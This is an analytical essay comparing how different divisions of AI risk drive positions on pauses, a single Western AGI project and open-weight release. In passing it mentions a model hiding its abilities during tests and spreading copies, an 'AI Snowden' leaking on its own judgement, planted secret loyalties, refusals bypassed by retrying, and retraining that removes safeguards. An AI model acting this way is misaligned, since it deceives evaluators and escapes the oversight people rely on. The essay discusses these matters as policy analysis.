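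In a follow-up, *All Watched Over* (2026), Barak opposes putting either the "good guys" or a "good AI" in charge. He points out that there were Soviet spies in the McCarthy era and terrorists when Edward Snowden worked with the National Security Agency, but that people later decided the loss of freedom had not been worth it.

Barak gives no probabilities, so his recommendations can't come from a numerical division and depend more on which futures he considers bad. He thinks rule by a few unelected people would be bad even if everyone were well off, while Alexander expects most successful coups to turn out fine. Two people with these views could agree on the probability of a coup and still disagree about how much control to accept.

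People who fear a power grab can also disagree about remedies. Davidson and his co-authors want AI systems to alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. Barak doesn't want an "AI Snowden" that leaks secrets on its own judgement, partly because an AI inside a classified facility would know too little about the outside world to recognise a power grab. He prefers AI monitors with clear rules about what they can report. The two proposals might be compatible if a legislature wrote those rules in advance.

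### Halting or slowing development

Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt. Their colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty for one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer.

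The division explains part of this recommendation. The treaty's drafters think humanity can probably survive misuse, war and extreme concentrations of power, but not a misaligned superintelligence. The absolute risk seems to matter more, though, because they argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and that argument is equally strong whether the 10% is most of the total risk or a quarter of it. They also believe that alignment researchers won't succeed in time. They admit that the treaty could make some kinds of authoritarian rule easier, but they still expect a lower risk of authoritarian rule under the treaty than on the current path. Someone who thinks most of the risk comes from dictators would want good evidence that the treaty lowers it.

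Alexander assigns slightly more risk to other dangers than to AI that wants to eliminate humanity, yet *My AI Opinions* mainly supports alignment work and a negotiated pause. He favors alignment work because he thinks the quality of a company's alignment team makes a large difference to the risk. He expects a good pause to provide 20 to 50 more years. But he gives only a 15% chance that talks would produce one if the United States approached China today, and he worries that a bad agreement could let countries that hadn't signed it take the lead. He sees no need to choose between alignment work and a pause, because a pause gives researchers more time and he thinks safety funders have enough money for both.

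Slowing AI development need not leave fewer people in control of AI. *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan would also spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, list solving alignment and avoiding concentrated power among its aims. People who are very worried about takeover can therefore still favour distributing power.

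The plan's most ambitious element is complete openness about AI research. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by an employee of the AI testing organisation METR, explains that this would make secret loyalties much harder to plant. But companies would lose extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The author thinks a narrower system of outside audits is more likely.

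### A single government-led project

The conflict between control and distribution is especially sharp over proposals for the US government to merge the leading AI projects. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers how a merger would affect racing, power and security. It would end competition between Western companies, and the merged project could probably spend more on protecting its models from theft. However, fewer outsiders would have the skill to expose a secret loyalty, and the project would have less reason to sell its best AI to everyone else. The effect on the race with China is unclear. Pooling computing power might give the United States a bigger lead and time to slow down, or it might push China to speed up.

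Forethought's researchers concluded that a single AI project was probably bad overall because it would concentrate power, but stressed their uncertainty. They put the risk from misalignment below 10% and had not modelled the trade-off between the two risks. One reader thought their argument depended entirely on that low estimate.

Suppose two people, Dana and Omar, both put total risk at 20%, but Dana puts most of it on takeover and Omar puts most of it on power concentration. Suppose also that a single project would cut takeover risk by a quarter and misuse risk by half, but raise power concentration risk by half. The project would increase Omar's estimate of total risk but could reduce Dana's.

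| Source | Dana, several projects | Dana, one project | Omar, several projects | Omar, one project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover | 16 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Misuse | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Power concentration | 2 | 3 | 12 | 18 |
| Total | 20 | 16 | 20 | 23 |

Dana should support the project and Omar should oppose it. Even if the project removed all takeover risk, Omar's total would only return to 20%. Dana's support is less secure than Omar's opposition, because her total would rise to 21.6% if the project intensified the race with China and raised takeover risk by a tenth.

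The project's design could matter more than the division. If good checks kept the rise in power-concentration risk to a tenth, Omar's total would fall to 18.2%, and he should support the project too. Forethought thinks that the difference between good and bad versions matters more than the number of projects. The government could, for example, limit the project to initial training and safety tests, then let private companies adapt the models and sell access. But the researchers had seen no convincing way to stop such a powerful project from ignoring its limits. Hadshar and the philosopher Will MacAskill would prefer a shared body that hires several competing developers, in an arrangement like Intelsat, which began as an international satellite organisation.

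Commenters on *Should there be just one western AGI project?* disagreed even about whether fewer projects would reduce takeover risk. One compared each new AGI to a ball drawn from an urn in which some balls are disasters. If each project has an independent 5% chance of producing a disaster, the overall chance is 5% with one project and 23% with five. Another commenter replied that one responsible company could prevent disasters at the others by finding a way to align AI and sharing it. If each company has an independent 40% chance of doing this, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 92%.

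Which calculation matters more depends on whether aligned AI can protect people from a misaligned rival. The person who replied thought it could for the next few years, but perhaps not once AI could design world-ending weapons. The first commenter doubted that companies would give such valuable research to competitors. That doubt seems reasonable and makes the 92% too optimistic.

Even people who are mainly worried about takeover may reject a single project. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rated four possible paths for MIRI:

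| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Permanent bad regime or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internationally agreed halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

No path is rated better than a halt on any risk, so someone who accepts these ratings should prefer a halt however they divide AI risk among the three categories. But the ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and the researchers concede that a halt would be difficult to implement. A halt may be the safest policy if it works, but not the best one to pursue if it is very unlikely to happen.

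Fear of concentrated power can also lead to the opposite conclusion from Forethought's. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants public ownership because he doesn't trust "oligarchs" with AI. Davidson and his co-authors advise governments to avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce other risks. An estimate that puts all power concentration in one category can't be used to settle this disagreement, because it doesn't separate coups by company heads from coups by presidents. *AI centralization and the One Ring* warns about a single project's power but concedes that high safety standards may be harder to coordinate among many projects.

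### When the smaller risk deserves the next unit of effort

The largest risk isn't always the best one to work on. The next unit of effort, say ten people working for a year, should go to the smaller risk if

smaller share × its rate of reduction > larger share × its rate of reduction

Dana attributes 80% of her total to takeover and 10% to power concentration. If one more unit cut takeover risk by 0.1%, it would remove 0.016 of her 16 points of takeover risk. The table compares this with using the same unit on power concentration.

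| Cut in power-concentration risk | Points removed | Better use of the unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.010 | Takeover |
| 0.8% | 0.016 | Either |
| 2% | 0.040 | Power concentration |

She estimates that the risk of AI takeover is eight times as large as the risk from power concentration, so work on power concentration would have to remove more than eight times the proportion of its risk for the same effort to be the better priority. A neglected problem can easily have such an advantage at first, because nobody has tried the simplest measures. This may be partly why the safety leaders surveyed in 2026 wanted more work on human takeover.

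The advantage of working on power concentration shrinks as more people join. If the first unit cuts power-concentration risk by 2% and each later unit is 10% less effective than the last, Dana should put eight units there and then switch to takeover. She should also consider who will do the work, since someone twice as effective on constitutional law as on alignment could reasonably work on coups even at the 0.5% rate in the first row. Alexander goes further and argues that even small differences in personal aptitude matter much more than which field is more effective overall.

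Dana's choice between the two problems doesn't depend on her total risk estimate. If the total doubled and the shares and rates stayed the same, each unit would remove twice as much risk from either problem. The total matters more when deciding how much to sacrifice for safety, as with a worldwide halt.

### Measures that help under every division

Some measures reduce several risks at once, so people can support them without agreeing on the shares:

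- **Strong security for AI models** makes it harder for terrorists to steal a model, for a misaligned AI to copy itself elsewhere, and for an insider to plant a secret loyalty.
- **Audits for hidden goals** can find both misalignment and secret loyalties. Researchers developed the method that Davidson and his co-authors recommend by looking for misaligned objectives.
- **Alignment research and monitoring** reduce takeover risk and, as Barak points out, give governments AI they can trust for oversight. Developers also need rules about whom the AI obeys.
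- **Screening DNA orders and detecting outbreaks early** help whether a person or an AI is behind an engineered virus. Early detection also helps against natural pandemics.
- **Strong AI for legislatures, courts and journalists** would help them investigate both a would-be dictator and a company that hides safety problems.
- **The ability to halt AI development** is useful even to people who don't want a halt now. Barnett and Scher call this an "Off Switch" and think it would also help against terrorism and international instability. MacAskill agrees in the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that having the option to slow down would be extremely valuable. Barak warns that very intrusive inspections could themselves concentrate power, so the design of the monitoring matters.

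Most of these measures do little about gradual disempowerment. Giving public institutions strong AI could help people notice it, but noticing wouldn't restore their influence. Barak also wants governments to share AI's economic gains widely. This should make society more stable, but it could leave people dependent on the state, as Kulveit and colleagues warn.

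## How the division affects views on open-weight release

Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets people use the model only through a service it controls. Several authors' positions on which is better don't fit the pattern that a division of risk might suggest, in which fear of terrorists is a reason for control and fear of a small ruling group is a reason for distribution.

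### What release changes

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair weak safeguards and withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) explains that releasing a model's weights permanently removes these options. The main remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the institute's hacking tasks, testers got past the refusals by trying a few more times.

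People with the weights can also retrain the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, report that as few as ten unrelated training examples have undone leading methods for removing dangerous knowledge. One skilled team can then publish the altered copy for everyone else. But not everyone who can download a model can run it. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 AI chips for that model, according to Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*

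Release can push each source of risk in either direction:

| Source | How release could raise the risk | How release could lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover | Outsiders make AI more capable; nobody can shut down every copy | Outside researchers can study and retrain the model |
| Misuse | Attackers remove safeguards and work unobserved | Defenders can adapt the model and run it privately |
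| Power concentration | Hostile governments and groups get capable AI | A few companies no longer control access |
| Gradual disempowerment | Cheaper AI replaces people sooner | People own the AI they depend on |

The effect of open-weight release on takeover risk is especially unclear. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that release makes it worse. A commenter on Greenblatt's analysis of open models suggested that it could, if a dangerous model hid its abilities during testing, the developer published it, and copies then spread across the internet by themselves. Another writer doubted that such copies would gain much power and worried more about AI inside influential institutions.

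### Greenblatt's case against campaigning

Greenblatt published his analysis in June 2025, soon after Anthropic said it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. He considered what would happen if anyone could download a model with that ability.

His estimate of 100,000 deaths a year is relative to a world where such models stay closed and have good safeguards. Most of the deaths come from an added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed about 30 million people. He puts that added chance at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. But 0.1% of 30 million is 30,000, so reaching his total would take an added chance of about 0.33% or some much deadlier pandemics. He does expect rare, extreme events to account for much of the harm, and he worries that one widely reported attack could inspire others.

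At $1 million to $10 million per life, the deaths would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubts that open weights would bring economic benefits that large. If nothing else mattered, he would consider release harmful overall.

However, he also saw a roughly 30% chance of AI takeover. Open weights let safety researchers outside the big companies retrain a model however they like, study a version that doesn't refuse requests, and examine its internal workings. Wider access makes the public more aware of what AI can do, which he thinks could also help prevent coups. He accepts that outsiders might use the weights to make AI more capable, but he thinks the reduction in larger risks probably outweighs the deaths.

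Release wouldn't have to lower the chance of takeover by much to prevent as many deaths as it caused. Suppose the released models cause 100,000 deaths a year for five years, and a takeover would kill half of the world's 8.2 billion people. The table shows the reduction needed in that case.

| Chance of takeover | Expected deaths from takeover | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (Greenblatt, June 2025) | 1.23 billion | 1 part in 2,500 |
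| 2.6% (Bentham's Bulldog) | 107 million | 1 part in 210 |
| 0.1% (invented) | 4 million | 1 part in 8 |

Greenblatt's argument works even with a much lower estimate of takeover than his own. Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance of takeover at 2.6%, and with that estimate, release would break even by lowering the chance to about 2.59%. Only someone who considers takeover almost impossible would need release to have a large effect on that chance for it to break even.

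Whether release raises or lowers the risk matters far more. If it raised Greenblatt's 30% estimate by one part in 2,500 instead of lowering it, expected deaths would double to a million. There is little evidence either way. One reader found little sign that safety researchers had used DeepSeek's largest open models, since most worked with smaller ones. If so, developers could publish small models for research and keep the largest closed, at least until the small ones became dangerous too. Someone replied that researchers did use models with 70 billion parameters and would move on to bigger ones. Greenblatt concedes that open weights would help much less if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

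He doesn't campaign for release, which he describes as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. But he thinks people focused on existential risk shouldn't campaign against it at this level of capability, because release is probably good by their own standards and open models are popular enough to make opposing them politically damaging. He also isn't persuaded that opposing these releases would set a useful precedent for stopping worse ones.

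He uses "campaigning" to mean activities such as lobbying and writing op-eds, so people can still say they think a release is too dangerous. He also supports pressing companies to keep their safety commitments and be honest about the dangers. He thinks developers of such models should at least remove virology from the training data and call for better screening of DNA orders.

### The capability at which he would change his mind

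Greenblatt expects release to become harmful once a model can significantly speed up AI research, perhaps by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or can copy itself and keep running without human help. He is less certain about models that greatly speed up developing new biological weapons, but thinks releasing them would probably be harmful too. He also opposes releases that reveal major unpublished advances in how to build AI.

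The first two thresholds are mainly about takeover, so his concern about takeover leads him to tolerate releasing one model but oppose releasing a more capable one. If researchers had basically solved misalignment, he might favour releasing very capable models, depending on the danger from biological weapons.

In August 2025, OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Greenblatt guessed that the release would cause about 2,000 additional deaths, but he tentatively supported it. He expected Redwood to find the model useful for safety research.

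The estimate of 2,000 deaths is much lower than 100,000 for at least two reasons. Greenblatt saw only about a 25% chance that the model met OpenAI's threshold for high biological and related risks, and similar models were already available. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on practical biology questions, and that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. A quarter of 100,000 is 25,000, so 2,000 would mean the release added 8% to the expected harm. This is a rough reconstruction, since Greenblatt didn't show his calculation or say what period the 2,000 deaths covered.

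A developer can always defend a release by pointing to rivals' models. A release's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what already exists, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can add up. Fifty releases that each caused 2,000 extra deaths would together cause 100,000. Greenblatt thought the total risk from models at this level was a better guide than comparisons with rivals, because companies that relied on comparisons could end up in a race to the bottom.

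### Alexander's argument from warning

Alexander took a neutral position on release in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026). He doubts that open models of this kind can last, but he would rather wait for that to become clear than use political capital to push for a ban.

He argues that governments resist even cheap precautions before a disaster but accept drastic measures afterwards, as they did with 9/11 and COVID-19. He concludes that safety advocates should demand early action only where the first visible disaster would come too late to act on. He counts AI takeover as such a case because a capable AI would hide its intentions until it could win, and alignment research may take years.

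Alexander thinks misuse doesn't meet this standard. If criminals used open models for hacking, companies would lose billions of dollars and governments would act long before the internet collapsed. Bioterrorism worries him more, but he notes that the median attack on Wikipedia's list of non-state incidents killed nobody. AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, so someone might first kill two people with anthrax letters instead of one. He expects governments to panic and ban everything at that point.

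He also gives the strongest counterargument, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between those two points. In a simple model where AI-assisted attacks happen at random at an average rate of r a year, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−rt). Here t is the time in which a warning would still be useful, after subtracting the time governments need to respond.

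| Attacks a year | Six months | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22% | 39% | 78% |
| 2 | 63% | 86% | Over 99% |

Alexander replies that AI will make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, which makes a warning more likely. But faster progress leaves less time for a warning to occur, and even with two attacks a year there is a 37% chance of no warning within six months.

The median is also a poor guide to the danger. If 999 of 1,000 attacks killed nobody and one killed 30 million people, the median death toll would be zero and the mean 30,000. Greenblatt's estimate mostly concerns rare, very deadly attacks like that one, and smaller attacks would not necessarily come first.

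A warning would help only if governments could still act on it. A ban could stop future releases but not recall models people have already downloaded. It would also have to cover other countries because, as Commey points out, American chip controls can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained.

Alexander expects hacking to get people's attention even if bioterrorism doesn't, but a hacking scare might not turn them against open models. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Commey reports that OpenAI's investigation identified one of its unreleased research models as the main cause. When Hugging Face's staff tried to use commercial closed models to analyse the attack, the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open model they ran themselves.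 After an incident like this, people could reasonably want more access to open models.

The argument that early attacks would give warning of worse ones is convincing for ordinary cybercrime but much weaker for engineered pandemics, because the first successful attack could be catastrophic.

Alexander has a separate reason not to worry much about takeover by open models. If companies learn to align their closed models, he expects those models to be about six months ahead of open ones and to help people prepare. If they don't, takeover will already be a danger without open models.

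### Openness as protection against concentrated power

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that relying on a few closed models weakens competition and "leaves critical technology in the hands of a few providers". They admitted that modified copies are hard to trace or reverse, but said defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Microsoft later counted more than 270 signatories.

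The signatures on the letter are poor evidence of how anyone at the signatory companies would divide existential risk. The letter is about competition, cost and security, and it doesn't mention dictatorship or AI takeover. Its signatories also have commercial reasons to support it. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Commey notes that a company can gain when its model becomes the standard. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed although most of their models are closed.

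Anthropic, which sells closed models, didn't sign. Amodei replied three days later in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*. His main fear is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or impose extreme repression. Misuse and serious alignment problems are his secondary concerns.

Amodei puts a form of power concentration first, but this doesn't lead him to favour openness. He argues that whether a government's models are open makes no difference to his main fear, and that the most dangerous model might be a secret one built for the Chinese army and security services. The letter's signatories worry about a few companies controlling AI. Open weights could weaken that control without reducing an authoritarian state's power.

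Amodei opposes a general ban on open models. He wants tighter controls on chips, action against companies that copy American models' abilities on an industrial scale, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Fortune (2026) quotes the investor David Sacks as writing that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute". That goes further than Amodei's statement, which would use tests to determine the risk of open models. But Alexander points out that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and Amodei doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails.

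Barak fears concentrated power too, but he prefers distribution to control partly because he expects control to fail. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he argues that open models keep improving, so nobody can block weapons-related information forever.

*An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026) proposes requiring companies to release the weights of every model they offer to the public, as a way to slow AI development. Companies could still keep internal models closed, so they might stop offering their best models to the public, which would concentrate power further.

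### Restrictions and tiered release

People who expect takeover to be the main danger can reach the opposite conclusion from Greenblatt's. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, Malo Bourgon of MIRI told a Canadian parliamentary committee that spreading very powerful models openly could make the world unstable and impossible to control. He wants a framework for knowing who can train such systems and what people may do with them. He would still openly release every model that doesn't pose those risks. His concern resembles Herd's worry about many people owning aligned AI, so part of it would remain even if alignment were solved.

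Tiered release is meant to keep some of the benefits of openness while limiting access to the most dangerous models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes letting developers open a model only as far as they can show that it is safe. Researchers could apply to download riskier models, as they do for sensitive medical data, or to work with them in a closed computing environment. Some models might never become open.

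Tse and colleagues, from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, propose three zones:

| Zone | Decision |
|---|---|
| Green | Publish the weights, with basic safety practices |
| Yellow | Release in stages or only to approved users |
| Red | Suspend release and evaluate again |

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Approved security partners tested it first, wider access followed, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues recommend stricter thresholds for open models than for closed ones, because developers have to judge an open model by what a capable attacker could turn it into. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) similarly bases access partly on whether safeguards survive attempts to train them away.

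These proposals could weaken Greenblatt's case for full release. If safety researchers can get the weights through an approved channel, their research doesn't require making the weights public. But the public would learn less about AI, and somebody would have to choose the approved users, which is a problem for people who fear concentrated power.

A staged release also has to last long enough to be useful. Commey models a period in which only selected defenders have the model. They benefit if they finish deploying their protections before attackers find a substitute and before public release. If defenders finish at a rate of μ a year, attackers find a substitute at a rate of λ, and the period lasts τ years, the probability of this is

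μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

If defenders take six months on average (μ = 2) and attackers are well equipped (λ = 0.95, Commey's illustrative figure), a six-month delay before releasing the weights gives defenders a 52% chance of finishing first. The eleven days between Kimi K3's launch as a hosted service and the release of its weights would give them 6%. Even an unlimited delay would give them only 68%, because attackers might find another model.

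### The lag and the balance of attack and defence

Open models trail closed ones, and the lag gives defenders across the industry time to prepare. In AISI's hacking tests, the lag was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 but had fallen to 4 to 7 months in July 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives 6 to 7 months for cyber abilities in October 2026, while another Epoch AI analysis found an average of 4 months for general ability between January and May. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests but only 4 to 6 on public ones, whose questions developers can see.

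Six months may be enough to fix a lot of software, but Amodei expects defence against a new pandemic virus to take years even in the best case. He therefore doubts the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Barak is also more hopeful about defence in cybersecurity than in biology, partly because AI could give small organisations round-the-clock security staff. Someone could therefore accept open models that are good at hacking and oppose those that are good at virology without changing how they divide the risk.

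The balance also depends on who the attackers are. In Commey's illustrative figures, well-equipped attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for a closed model, and defenders take 1.43 years. After one year, 39% of those attackers and 50% of defenders would still lack a substitute, so release would help a larger share of defenders. But Greenblatt's estimate is about amateurs, and an amateur with no other way to get such a model would gain nearly the full benefit of release. Commey's rates are not measurements, and he finds that any of the policies he compares can be best, depending on the inputs.

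### Does the division predict the position?

Among these authors, the division predicts views on release poorly:

| Author | Main concern | Position on release |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Takeover, about 70% of his total | Don't campaign against models that help amateurs; releasing models that speed up AI research is probably harmful |
| Bourgon | Loss of control | Keep dangerous models closed |
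| Alexander | Split almost evenly between hostile AI and other dangers | Neutral, because misuse should give warning |
| Amodei | Authoritarian governments | No general ban; test all capable models |
| Barak | Concentrated power | Only narrow restrictions |

Greenblatt and Bourgon share a main concern but disagree about open-weight release. The same is true of Amodei and the people who want open weights as a check on large companies. Fear of fast AI progress doesn't determine someone's view on release either. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, lists OpenAI among the supporters of the open-weight letter, and OpenAI's chief scientist among 1,324 AI company employees who asked the US government to help develop ways to slow automated AI research.

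Views on whether there will be warning before a catastrophe, how far open models lag behind closed ones, and the balance of attack and defence explain positions on open-weight release better than the division of risk does. Alexander would have much less reason to stay neutral if he expected the first AI-assisted attack to kill millions, and Amodei would have less reason to demand tests if he trusted defenders to keep up. Greenblatt's position depends mostly on whether outside research lowers the risk of takeover more than outside development raises it.

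The division still limits which arguments a person can use. Someone who puts the chance of AI takeover at one in a million can't justify 100,000 deaths a year by pointing to alignment research. Someone who expects every human ruler to be harmless has little reason to accept more misuse to spread power. Most authors covered here fall well between those extremes, and a forecast about the next few open models can change their position more easily than a different division of the risk can.
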